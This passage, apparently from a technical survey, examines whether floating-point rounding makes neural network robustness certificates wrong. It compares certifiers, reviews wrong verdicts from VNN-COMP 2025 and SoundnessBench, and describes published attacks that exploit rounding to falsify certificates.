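Together these give f(x') ≥ f(x) − Lε − E_ctr − E_ball. The check certifies x if

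f(x) − Lε − (E_ctr + E_ball) > 0

for every competing class. In other words, the slack must exceed the sum of the two error bounds.

In the two-layer network with invented weights from the previous section, the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, so at a radius of 0.3 it can fall by at most 0.54. The rounding bound was 0.0043 for the ball, and is 0.0042 at the centre because the input there has a slightly smaller norm. The check that allows for rounding therefore requires a slack of more than their sum, 0.0085. An input with a margin of 0.6 has a slack of 0.06 and passes. An input with a margin of 0.545 has a slack of 0.005, so it passes the ordinary check but fails the one that allows for rounding.

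The error formulas hold only if no number in the computation exceeds the format's maximum, which is about 3.4 × 10^38 for float32. The certifier therefore also verifies, layer by layer, that no input in the ball can cause an overflow. All the networks that Murray tested passed this check easily in float32 and float64.

L and the error bounds also require spectral norms that are never underestimated. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, is a simple upper bound, but on Murray's networks it overestimates each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied across layers, these overestimates inflate L by a factor of 10^4 to 10^10, and no input would pass. Gram iteration removes most of the excess. It replaces a matrix A with AᵀA 12 times in succession, squaring the spectral norm each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result and undoes the squarings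 with 12 square roots. Even if the final Frobenius norm is too large by a factor of 11, the roots reduce that to a factor of 1.0006.

Tobler and colleagues ran this iteration in exact rational arithmetic, which took tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs it in float64, bounds the rounding error of each step and adds the bounds to the result. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 network, and the norms agree with the exact ones to within 4 parts in 10^11. The computation runs once per network, and the check then takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor.

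### What the check costs

Murray compared the ordinary check with the floating-point one on six fully connected ReLU networks, all trained for Lipschitz certification and running in float32. The networks cover the three image sets already introduced, the particle-physics data set HIGGS, and two versions of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters with 62 classes (ByClass) or 47 (Balanced). The percentages are shares of the whole test set, including inputs the network misclassifies. The last two columns use extra measurements from a float64 run.

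| Network | Radius | Test inputs | Ordinary check | Floating-point check | Error at centre measured | Activations measured too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10,000 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.62% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 10,000 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.80% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 10,000 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 30.14% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 0.1 | 500,000 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 78.21% | 81.62% |
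| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 116,323 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.59% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 18,800 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 75.80% | 76.24% |

On MNIST the floating-point check withdraws 24 of 9,574 certificates. On CIFAR-10 it withdraws 2,722 of 4,612, well over half.

An input that fails the floating-point check may still be safe. The check uses worst-case bounds instead of the actual deviations and does not account for conservatism, so it can reject an input whose real errors are far below the bounds or whose real margin never falls by the full Lε. These are therefore counts of certificates that this bound could not prove, and some, all or none of the 2,722 withdrawn certificates could be false.

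The HIGGS networks illustrate the difference. The loss described in the previous section grew with layer width, but the share of inputs that pass the ordinary check stayed near 82.5%. The worst-case bound grew, but there is little evidence that the wider networks left much less room for error.

### Why CIFAR-10 loses so much

CIFAR-10's larger loss comes from the data and the radius rather than the size of the network, since Murray gave EMNIST-ByClass the same hidden layers and it lost only 1.16 points. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers being rounded, so the error bounds grow with the length of the input vector. The permitted fall in the margin, Lε, grows with the radius. The rounding bound is therefore large relative to Lε when the input is long and the radius is small.

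CIFAR-10 inputs have a length of about 29.2, against 10.6 for EMNIST-ByClass, and the radius is less than half as large. The length is 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST-ByClass. Murray measures the effect with a "conservatism ratio", the average of E_ctr + E_ball divided by the average of Lε. (Despite its name, it describes the rounding bound and not the conservatism defined earlier.)

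| Network | Input length ÷ radius | Average rounding bound ÷ average Lε |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-ByClass | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS, width 512 | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the allowance for rounding is thus slightly larger than the allowance for the perturbation. On average, the floating-point check at a radius of 0.141 is about as strict as the ordinary check at twice that radius.

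Length and radius probably don't explain the whole difference. Between EMNIST-ByClass and CIFAR-10, the first column rises by a factor of 6 and the second by a factor of nearly 14. The first-layer sums are also about four times as long on CIFAR-10, which makes their worst-case factor four times as large and could account for much of the remaining difference.

The CIFAR-10 network is also a weak classifier, with an accuracy of 57.74%, so many of its inputs lie close to a decision boundary whether the arithmetic is exact or floating-point. Murray attacked every test image and found a perturbation within the radius that changed the network's answer for 33.4% of them. The ordinary check certifies 46.12%. The attack found no such perturbation for the remaining 20.5%, but the check didn't certify them, which suggests that the Lipschitz constant substantially overestimates this network's sensitivity.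 If it does so for the certified images too, the overestimate protects them from rounding error in addition to the slack in the check.

### What float64 measurements recover

A user who can run the network in float64 before deploying it can tighten the bounds. The float64 comparison described in the previous section can replace most of E_ctr at the centre. On CIFAR-10, this raises the certified share from 18.90% to 30.14%.

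That comparison covers only x, so E_ball needs another approach. Much of its looseness comes from the recursion overestimating the activations. Murray replaces the recursion's estimate with the length of each layer's activations at x, measured in float64, plus the most that length could change when the input moves by ε. On CIFAR-10, this means that only the radius of 0.141 is multiplied by the worst-case norms, instead of the entire input length of 29.2. The resulting bound is still proven for every input in the ball.

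With both measurements, the certifier recovers about half of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates, four-fifths of those on HIGGS, and 55% to 63% on the other four networks, taking 5 to 16 milliseconds per input. Each recovered certificate is now proved for the float32 network, so it was true when the standard bound removed it. On CIFAR-10, at least 1,405 of the 2,722 lost certificates were true. It is still unknown whether the other 1,317 were.

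When the network itself runs in float64, the floating-point check costs nothing. It certifies exactly the same inputs as the ordinary check on every network. This is what an even spread of slack would predict. In float32 the check withdraws about 35,500 certificates across the six test sets. The unit roundoff of float64 is 2^29 times smaller, and the bounds shrink in proportion. If the number of inputs with slack below the bound shrinks equally, the expected loss in float64 is less than 0.0001 certificates. (In float16 the check certifies nothing at all, a case for the section on low-precision formats.)

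The same scaling gives a rough estimate of the risk in float32. On HIGGS, the check withdraws 30,600 certificates because their slack is below the bound. If slack is evenly spread and the actual deviations are 10,000 times smaller than the bound, about three of the 500,000 inputs have slack below the actual deviation. If the deviations are 100 times smaller, about 300 do. Even then, certificates for those inputs could be false only if the inputs also had almost no conservatism. Still, a large enough test set will include a few certificates with less slack than rounding error, so the estimate of 0.01 per 10,000 shouldn't be taken as zero.

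### A second verifier on the same networks

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, could already account for floating-point execution. Its graphics-card version, GPUPoly, propagates bounds by substituting each neuron's linear bounds back through the network until only the input remains, then evaluates the result over all permitted inputs. GPUPoly rounds its own arithmetic outward to keep the bounds valid. It also widens every product by one unit in the last binary place to cover the network's rounding.

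That unit depends on the format in which GPUPoly itself is running. To certify a float32 network, the analysis must run in float32, and its own outward rounding then accumulates through the layers. In this configuration, as shipped, it certifies almost nothing on four of the five image networks that Murray tried. (HIGGS is missing from the comparison because ERAN accepts only images.)

A comparison with such a weakened analysis would show little about the effect of covering the network's rounding. Murray therefore built a more favourable version, the comparator. It runs the analysis in float64 and widens each product by the largest float32 rounding error, a relative 2^-24. It covers the rounding of additions only to float64 precision and ignores the rounding of the input to float32. The comparator therefore underestimates float32 rounding, which gives GPUPoly an advantage, and isn't a sound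 float32 verifier. With the constants set for float64, it gave the same verdict as the shipped float64 version on every input.

GPUPoly also had a smaller region to certify. It limits the change in each pixel, whereas Murray's radius limits the Euclidean distance. Dividing that radius by the square root of the number of pixels gives the per-pixel limit for a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. For MNIST, this limit is 0.3 / 28, or about 0.0107.

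The next table counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified, so its percentages are lower than those above.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | Comparator, float32 | GPUPoly as shipped, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
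| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

Except on MNIST, the comparator keeps between 1.3% and 70% of what GPUPoly certifies in real arithmetic. Murray's check with measurements keeps at least 98.3% on four of the networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. The measurements explain only part of this difference, because without them the check still keeps more than 95% on the same four networks and 47% on CIFAR-10. Murray's check is also faster than the comparator, which took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

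Murray attributes the difference to where each method adds its allowance for rounding. Murray's check subtracts a single rounding term from the margin, and that term grows from layer to layer with the spectral norms. GPUPoly widens each product, and the widened intervals are multiplied together as it substitutes back through the layers.

All five networks were trained in a way that suits a Lipschitz certifier, so the comparison favours Murray's method. On Fashion MNIST, GPUPoly is 30 points behind even in real arithmetic. An ordinary network, trained without a limit on its sensitivity, might have a Lipschitz constant so large that Murray's check would certify nothing, and GPUPoly could then do better.

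The comparison also shows that losing a certificate proves little. Both methods analyse the same Fashion MNIST network running in the same format, so the rounding errors they have to cover come from the same computation. Accounting for those errors lowers Murray's result by 1.1 percentage points and the comparator's by 31.9, even though the comparator works with a smaller region and leaves out some of the rounding. Nearly all of that difference must come from the bounds. Showing that any of the lost certificates is false would require finding an input inside the radius that the float32 network classifies differently.

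## Do wrong certificates arise on ordinary networks and inputs?

If slack is spread evenly, float32 rounding should falsify well under one certificate per 10,000 test images. A direct way to check this estimate is to search near untuned certified inputs for counterexamples to their certificates.

### A search around certified test images

Murray ran this check on the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in float32, at their standard radii. The certifier used exact rational arithmetic, so it introduced no rounding errors of its own. For each certified test image, a gradient attack searched the ball for an image that the float32 network puts in a different class. The attack repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. Murray allowed only images whose pixels take one of the 256 values of an ordinary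 8-bit file. The search found no counterexample for any of the about 22,500 certified test images across the three networks.

A search like this can disprove a certificate but can't confirm one. Changing every MNIST pixel by at most one grey level moves the image by at most 28/255, or about 0.11, so the ball of radius 0.3 contains at least 2^784 8-bit images. The attack tries very few of them. It also follows the slope of the margin, while rounding errors vary irregularly from one image to the next, so it could easily miss an image that crosses the decision boundary only because of rounding.

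The same search did refute about 600 certificates on copies of the three networks that Murray had altered to make rounding errors roughly a million times larger. If the number of refuted certificates falls in proportion to the errors, the search should refute about 0.0006 certificates on the unaltered networks, so it had almost no chance of finding any. Its failure there is consistent with the slack estimate. The new figure is also rough, but it accounts for conservatism, because each of the 600 counterexamples had to overcome it.

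The result covers only small, fully connected networks trained for Lipschitz certification, running on software that rounds every operation in the standard way. The certifier is also conservative, unlike a complete verifier. Many real inputs don't lie on an 8-bit grid, such as resized images or the particle-physics measurements in HIGGS. Murray concludes that the real-arithmetic certifier is sound in practice for these networks, images and radii, but only because the networks' rounding errors are tiny, which the certifier never checks.

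### Wrong verdicts in routine use

Complete verifiers have given wrong answers without anyone trying to fool them. Jia and Rinard mention, citing Wang and colleagues (2018) and Guidotti and colleagues (2020), that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally produced incorrect results on large benchmarks. Reluplex extends a standard method for linear programs to handle ReLUs, and MIPVerify is the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Both compute in floating point, and Jia and Rinard give the errors as a reason to worry about floating-point error in verifiers. But they don't trace any case to rounding, or say whether the wrong results were certificates or supposed counterexamples.

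They also cite Guidotti and colleagues for cases where MIPVerify returned NaN on pruned networks (networks with some weights or neurons removed). NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. It is a visible failure rather than a false certificate, but a carelessly written program could turn it into one. The test "is NaN less than zero?" is false, so a check for negative margins would find none. There is no sign that this happened, and the cause of the NaNs is unknown.

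An annual competition for verifiers provides the fullest record of wrong verdicts. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven verifiers did on 16 main benchmarks, including image classifiers, sentence classifiers and networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For each query, the verifier tries to determine whether some permitted input violates a stated property. "Sat" means such an input exists, and the verifier has to supply it. "Unsat" means none exists, so an "unsat" answer to a robustness query is a certificate. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

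The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When verifiers disagree, the organisers run the supposed counterexample through the network. If it violates the property, the "unsat" answers are wrong. A false certificate therefore goes unnoticed if no verifier finds a counterexample. The published counts of incorrect results also include "sat" answers without a valid counterexample, so not every counted result is a false certificate.

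The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10^-6 for counterexamples. Wu (2025) explains in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that they did this because some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding must have affected the result on at least one machine, and a certificate covering such an input is false on the machine where the violation occurs.

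| Verifier | Benchmark | Incorrect, strict scoring | Incorrect, tolerance of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | safeNLP (sentences) | 21 | 403 |
| SobolBox | SAT-ReLU (encoded logic formulas) | 33 | 33 |
| SobolBox | ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 1 | 1 |
| NNV | CIFAR-100 (images) | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | SoundnessBench (planted counterexamples) | 0 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | SoundnessBench | 0 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 4 |
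| NeuralSAT | TinyImageNet (images) | 1 | 1 |
| CORA | safeNLP | 1 | 1 |
| CORA | cersyve (control systems) | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 62 | 495 |

The other two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no incorrect results under either scoring. α,β-CROWN won the competition with 1,493 "unsat" answers on the main benchmarks, none of which were refuted. Some of these queries were harder than randomly chosen ones, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed the images that a simple bound-propagation method could certify. This probably removed many images with plenty of slack.

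### Causes of the competition errors

SobolBox produced 437 of the 495 incorrect results, and these have little to do with floating point. The tool samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones by local optimisation, and outputs "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Exact arithmetic wouldn't make them reliable, because failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

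NNV's 19 errors may have a similar explanation. Besides its proof methods, NNV has a statistical mode that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues don't say where the team used it, but the results suggest the team used it on CIFAR-100. NNV answered "unsat" on 190 of the 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN, the winner, proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29. NNV's proof methods are unlikely to have done so much better than the winner's when NNV proved nothing on the similar TinyImageNet benchmark.

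The strict scoring misses many wrong answers. On the 1,080 safeNLP queries, it credits α,β-CROWN with 647 counterexamples and SobolBox with 795 "unsat" answers. These total 1,442, so at least 362 queries received both. Presumably many counterexamples fell just short of a violation when the organisers replayed them.

Kaulen and colleagues attribute such failures to rounding differences between machines. An attack that stops at its first success will often end just across the boundary, where a small difference can undo the violation. But it would be surprising if the attacks on hundreds of sentence queries all ended within 10^-6 of the boundary. Attacks also tend to push inputs to the edge of the permitted region, where rounding can leave them slightly outside. If the tolerance applies to the region as well as the outputs, this could explain many of the failed replays. In either case, the property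 need not be borderline, because a longer attack might find a clear violation.

NeuralSAT's five errors on image classifiers are harder to explain. On CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT has 25 valid counterexamples and four errors, while α,β-CROWN has 29 valid counterexamples. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT has 37 and one error, while α,β-CROWN has 38. The errors are therefore probably on queries that do have counterexamples, where NeuralSAT either returned "unsat" or supplied a counterexample that failed by more than the tolerance. Rounding could still have caused a false certificate, since the counts don't show how far the valid counterexamples lay beyond the boundary. CORA's error on cersyve fits the same pattern, since CORA was right on all six true properties and five of the six false ones. The causes of all these errors are unknown, as is the cause of CORA's single error on safeNLP.

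Two disputed certificates from PyRAT are the best candidates for errors caused by rounding on ordinary networks. They concern the MetaRoom classifiers, which recognise indoor objects while the camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. PyRAT certified 97 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples for the other three, while three other verifiers each found five. Two of PyRAT's certificates therefore conflict with counterexamples that count only with the tolerance. PyRAT ran without a graphics card and the three other verifiers ran with one, so the network may have given different answers on the two kinds of machine. If so, the certificates could be true on one and false on the other. The counterexamples could also have lain slightly outside the permitted region, in which case PyRAT was right.

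Without SobolBox, NNV and the planted counterexamples, nine incorrect results remain. The other five verifiers have about 5,650 credited "unsat" answers under the tolerant scoring. Even if all nine were false certificates, that would be fewer than one known failure per 600 certificates, from all causes combined.

### Planted counterexamples

The competition can detect a false certificate only if someone finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) removes this limitation by planting 206 counterexamples in advance across 26 networks, which cover fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs. Each network is trained to misclassify its planted counterexamples but classify most other inputs correctly, even under attack. Ordinary attacks find nothing, so the verifier has to run its proof procedure, where any fault can show up.

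The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The 30 errors in the table come from the 2025 competition, which used a version with 50 queries, where the correct answer was always "sat". By then α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark for the competition, answered all 50 correctly. NeuralSAT was right on 30 and wrong on 12, and CORA gave 18 answers, all wrong. According to the benchmark's description, an "unsat" answer to one of its queries probably indicates a bug in the verifier.

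Rounding in the network is a less likely cause here than it would be for an unplanned counterexample, because the network learned in training to misclassify the planted input. The real-arithmetic network should therefore misclassify it too, unless the wrong class wins by an extremely small amount. If it does, no correct proof for that network is possible, and the verifier must be at fault, through either rounding or a programming error. The strict scoring credited all 30 wrong answers, so the counterexamples supplied by α,β-CROWN may have been borderline on replay. The "unsat" answers are still wrong, because the planted counterexamples exist by construction.

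The benchmark shows that a verifier can have a serious fault that years of ordinary use don't reveal. The same fault might affect certificates for ordinary networks without anyone noticing. The failure rate on the benchmark's networks doesn't estimate the rate on ordinary ones, because ordinary networks aren't trained to hide misclassified inputs from attacks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) keeps the benchmark and adds a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

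### A benchmark with no slack

The most direct claim that rounding causes wrong verdicts on a standard benchmark comes from Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. They used SAT-ReLU, in which each network encodes a logical formula. A counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so the correct verdict is known. These networks are constructed rather than trained, and the construction leaves no margin for rounding error.

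Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain the encoding in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Each logical variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. To penalise values in between, the network computes

x − max(2x − 1, 0)

which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The second output, y₂, adds up these terms. A further hidden unit for each clause of the formula outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these units. A satisfying assignment exists if and only if some input gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.

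The first output can never exceed 1, and the second can never fall below 0, so every counterexample lies exactly on both thresholds. For the simplest formula, which just requires x to be true, the clause unit computes max(1 − x, 0), so y₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1. If one rounding in the wrong direction lowers a verifier's upper bound for y₁ from 1 to 0.99999994, the next float32 number below 1, the verifier will rule out the only counterexample and return "unsat".

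The network's weights and biases are small integers, and the inputs at a counterexample are all 0 or 1, so float32 computes every sum exactly. The deviation discussed in earlier sections is therefore zero at the counterexample, and any false "unsat" must come from the verifier rather than the network's execution.

Tsao and Talbot picked nine of the 100 queries and ran five verifiers with a limit of five minutes. They switched off the attacks that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT normally use to look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Two of the small queries, both with counterexamples, then produced wrong answers:

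| Verifier | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | wrong "unsat" | wrong "unsat" |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics card | wrong "unsat" | unknown |
| PyRAT, CPU | timeout | timeout |
| PyRAT, graphics card | wrong "unsat" | wrong "unsat" |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and graphics card | correct | correct |
| Marabou, CPU | correct | correct |
| JET, CPU and graphics card | correct | correct |

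JET, Tsao and Talbot's own solver, represents every number by an interval and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value stays inside. It made no errors, but it solved only two of the nine queries. PyRAT rounds outward in the same way on the CPU. Its GPU version loses this guarantee because it relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

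Tsao and Talbot blame floating-point arithmetic, which is plausible given that there is no slack, but they did not trace the errors to a particular operation. α,β-CROWN's different answers on the CPU and the graphics card also suggest a floating-point cause, although a difference in speed could have changed the course of the search too. PyRAT's CPU version ran out of time on both queries, so it doesn't confirm that outward rounding would have fixed the problem.

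A mistake in how a verifier handles the threshold would look the same. In the competition's version of the benchmark, a counterexample needs y₁ ≥ 1, so an input that gives exactly 1 counts. A verifier could correctly compute that y₁ is at most 1 and then wrongly conclude that it never reaches 1. This programming error would occur even in exact arithmetic.

These errors disappear when the attacks are switched on. In the competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 SAT-ReLU queries correctly, and PyRAT gave no incorrect results on them. Tsao and Talbot's experiment therefore exposes a weakness in the proof procedures, but a user who left the attacks on would probably not have seen it on these queries.

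Some properties have no slack, even on standard components. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give a float32 counterexample in which an input of 15 returns 0.9375 and an input about 0.000003 larger returns 0.93749994. They tested 57 such properties of common activation functions by brute force, and 13 failed. A real-arithmetic proof that SoftSign never decreases therefore does not hold for ordinary float32 code, even without an adversary. Robustness at a standard radius usually has slack, so rounding is less likely to break it.

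### Rounding or programming errors?

Of the 495 incorrect results in the competition's tolerant scoring, 437 come from sampling instead of proof, and another 19 probably come from a statistical method. Of the remaining 39, the 30 on *SoundnessBench* probably come from bugs, two may come from rounding, and seven have no known cause. Outside the competition, *SoundnessBench* found bugs in three established verifiers, and Tsao and Talbot found five wrong answers that probably come from rounding in the verifier. Bugs and methods that were never sound therefore account for far more of the known wrong verdicts than rounding does. Nobody has traced any of the recorded errors on ordinary trained networks to rounding.

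Solver tolerances are a third possible cause, but the evidence for them is even weaker. Tsao and Talbot used Gurobi to solve a system of six trigonometric equations and compared its solution with intervals guaranteed to contain a true one. Three of the six values fell outside their intervals, by less than 4 × 10^-14. Gurobi's default tolerances allow much larger errors, and the equations are unrelated to neural networks. The test confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but it isn't an example of a wrong verdict.

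Modelling floating point exactly doesn't protect a verifier from ordinary bugs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose C program verifiers, which are meant to follow the machine's arithmetic, on 912 neural network programs with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. Poor support for mathematical functions such as the exponential was one suspected cause, but supplying explicit code for them made little difference.

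The record probably undercounts rounding errors. A bug can make a bound wrong by whole logits, which leaves counterexamples that an ordinary attack may find. A certificate that fails only through rounding may have a single counterexample, just across the boundary, and most attacks would miss it. Even if an attack found it, the violation might disappear on the organisers' machine. The true number of rounding failures could be many times the recorded number and still be small, because the slack estimate and Murray's search both suggest that very few ordinary certificates are close enough to the boundary for rounding to matter.

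## What if only the input or the radius is chosen to cause failure?

An attacker who cannot change the network can exploit only its ordinary rounding errors, which in float32 usually move the margin by 10^-7 to 10^-5 logits. Few ordinary inputs at standard radii pass certification by so little, but an attacker can create such a case by altering the image or choosing the radius so that the certifier barely passes it.

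### Dimming an image until the verifier barely certifies it

Jia and Rinard targeted the complete verifier MIPVerify by altering the image. They used two small convolutional networks trained to resist attacks. MIPVerify certifies 94.63% of the MNIST test images when each pixel may change by up to 0.1, and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images when the limit is 2/255.

The attack starts from a test image that MIPVerify certifies and multiplies every pixel by a brightness factor. At a factor of 0 the image is black, and the certificate for the original class normally no longer holds. A binary search between 0 and 1 then narrows the interval where the verdict changes, with the goal of finding a certified and an uncertified factor less than 10^-7 apart. The solver often became extremely slow near the change. After a timeout, the search divided the remaining interval into 16 parts and tried those instead.

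Next, the attack must find the image with the smallest margin in the ball around the dimmed image. Jia and Rinard subtract a threshold from the margin and use MIPVerify to check whether the result stays positive throughout the ball. If the threshold is too high, the verifier returns an image whose margin does not exceed it. Once the passing and failing thresholds are within 10^-7 logits of each other, the returned image has practically the smallest margin in the ball.

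In exact arithmetic, that image should still get the original class, but by a tiny margin. The last step is to search for a nearby image that the running network puts in a different class because of rounding. The search adds random noise of at most 2 × 10^-7 per pixel to patches of the image, keeps any change that lowers the running network's margin, and repeats this 1,000 times without leaving the ball. Float32 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10^-8 apart, so each round moves a bright pixel by at most about three representable values. Gradients are little help at this scale because rounding errors jump irregularly from one input to the next.

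### Why there is always such an image

Training cannot remove these inputs. For a fixed radius and class, let m(x) be the smallest real margin for that class anywhere in the ball around x. The margin is continuous and a small shift of x moves the ball only slightly, so m is continuous. It is positive where the network robustly predicts that class and negative where the network predicts another class. Along a straight line between two such inputs, m takes every value in between, including values as close to zero as the attacker likes. This holds for every continuous network that is robust at some input and does not give all inputs the same class.

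Constructing such inputs does not show how common they are. Suppose, for illustration, that an image's worst margin falls at a constant rate by 10 logits between full brightness and black. The worst margin is then positive but below 10^-6 logits over one ten-millionth of the brightness range. Dimming images at random would hit this interval about once in ten million tries, whereas a binary search would find it in about 24 steps. Accidental failures can therefore be extremely rare even when deliberate ones are easy to construct.

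### How often the attack works

Jia and Rinard sampled 32 certified images from each data set and attacked five convolution implementations, for a total of 320 cases. They found counterexamples in 82 cases and checked in both float32 and float64 that each lay inside the permitted region.

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
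| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |
| Total, of 160 | 16 | 66 |

Winograd convolution, which has the largest rounding errors, failed in half of its 64 cases. The other four implementations failed in 8 to 18 cases each.

The overall success rate of 26% mostly reflects how close the solver got to the boundary. The final random search succeeded in all 35 cases where the near-worst image had a margin below 8.3 × 10^-7 logits on the attacked implementation. In 18 of these, the margin was already negative, so the image MIPVerify returned was a counterexample before any noise was added. In the cases that failed, the starting margin was too large, up to 3.7 logits. Jia and Rinard attribute this to solver timeouts and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. More solver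 time would probably have raised the success rate. Timeouts may also explain the lower rate on MNIST, because the larger permitted change leaves more ReLUs undecided, giving the solver more on-off variables to search.

One success started from a margin of 3.2 × 10^-4 logits, which would be a surprisingly large rounding error, but the real margin may have fallen too. If a timeout stopped the threshold search early, the starting image was not yet the worst in the ball, and the random search could lower the real margin as well as exploit rounding. Over 1,000 rounds the noise can accumulate to 2 × 10^-4 per pixel, enough for a real drop of that size.

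Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete bound-propagation verifier and a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 original images and none of the dimmed ones. A dimmed image has almost no real margin left in the worst case, so any noticeable overestimate by CROWN prevents certification. The attacker could dim an image less, to the point where CROWN barely certifies it, but the rounding error would still have to exceed CROWN's overestimate to make the certificate false.

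The experiment does not show how large that protection is. CROWN would have failed to certify most of these images even if it overestimated the fall in the margin by only a thousandth of a logit. Even that is at least a hundred times the usual float32 rounding error. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to make CROWN certify incorrectly, which is a much stronger form of attack.

### Keeping the image and choosing the radius

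Jin and colleagues object that a dimmed image is synthetic and that its counterexample lies outside the certified ball of the original test image. Their own attack does not alter the test images.

For a linear classifier, the reported radius is the distance to the decision boundary. The shortest path to the boundary follows the weight vector, so the attack moves the input by that radius in that direction. It then samples thousands of nearby perturbations, shifting each coordinate by at most two representable numbers. The attack succeeds if one of these perturbations stays within the reported radius and changes the class.

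This certifier has no slack or conservatism to absorb upward rounding of the radius. Jin and colleagues compared the float64 radius with tight interval bounds on random classifiers and found it too large in about half the cases, by around 10^-15. This explains why the success rate levels off near 50% under the weak threat model. The rate is lower under the strong model, which requires the true distance to lie within the radius, because a gap of 10^-15 often contains no floating-point input.

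The difference between the threat models is larger on real data. Jin and colleagues trained 45 linear classifiers on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. Under the weak model they found counterexamples for 44 classifiers, with success rates as high as 23.24%, for the digits 1 and 5. Under the strong model they succeeded on 11, at rates of 0.05% to 0.16%. With about 2,000 test images per pair, that is roughly 15 successes in 90,000 attempts. In one weak-model example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius is 333.6087764918925 and the perturbation's computed length is 333.6087764918924.

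Neural network verifiers often take a radius as input and either certify it or do not, rather than report one. Jin and colleagues therefore looked for an adversarial example by moving the image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10^-5, each following the exact gradient of the network's current linear piece. When the class changed, they measured the distance from the original image and asked the verifier to certify that distance as the radius. The adversarial example they had already found would contradict any such certificate.

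| Verifier | Network | Examples found | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 1 hidden neuron, positive weights, digits 0 and 1 only | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |

(They also attacked randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold only with high probability.)

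In the last row, an ordinary network gets wrong certificates for 15.8% of natural test images, but at radii chosen to cause failure. Each radius is the length of a known adversarial perturbation, which ends at most one small step past the boundary. This is similar to dimming, except that the radius is adjusted instead of the brightness. The 15.8% is therefore a failure rate at radii where a certificate is only just false, and it can't be compared with the error rate at a standard radius.

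### How much of the solver result is really rounding?

Jin and colleagues attribute these failures to floating-point rounding. The step size allows a rough check, though what follows is inferred from their numbers, not measured.

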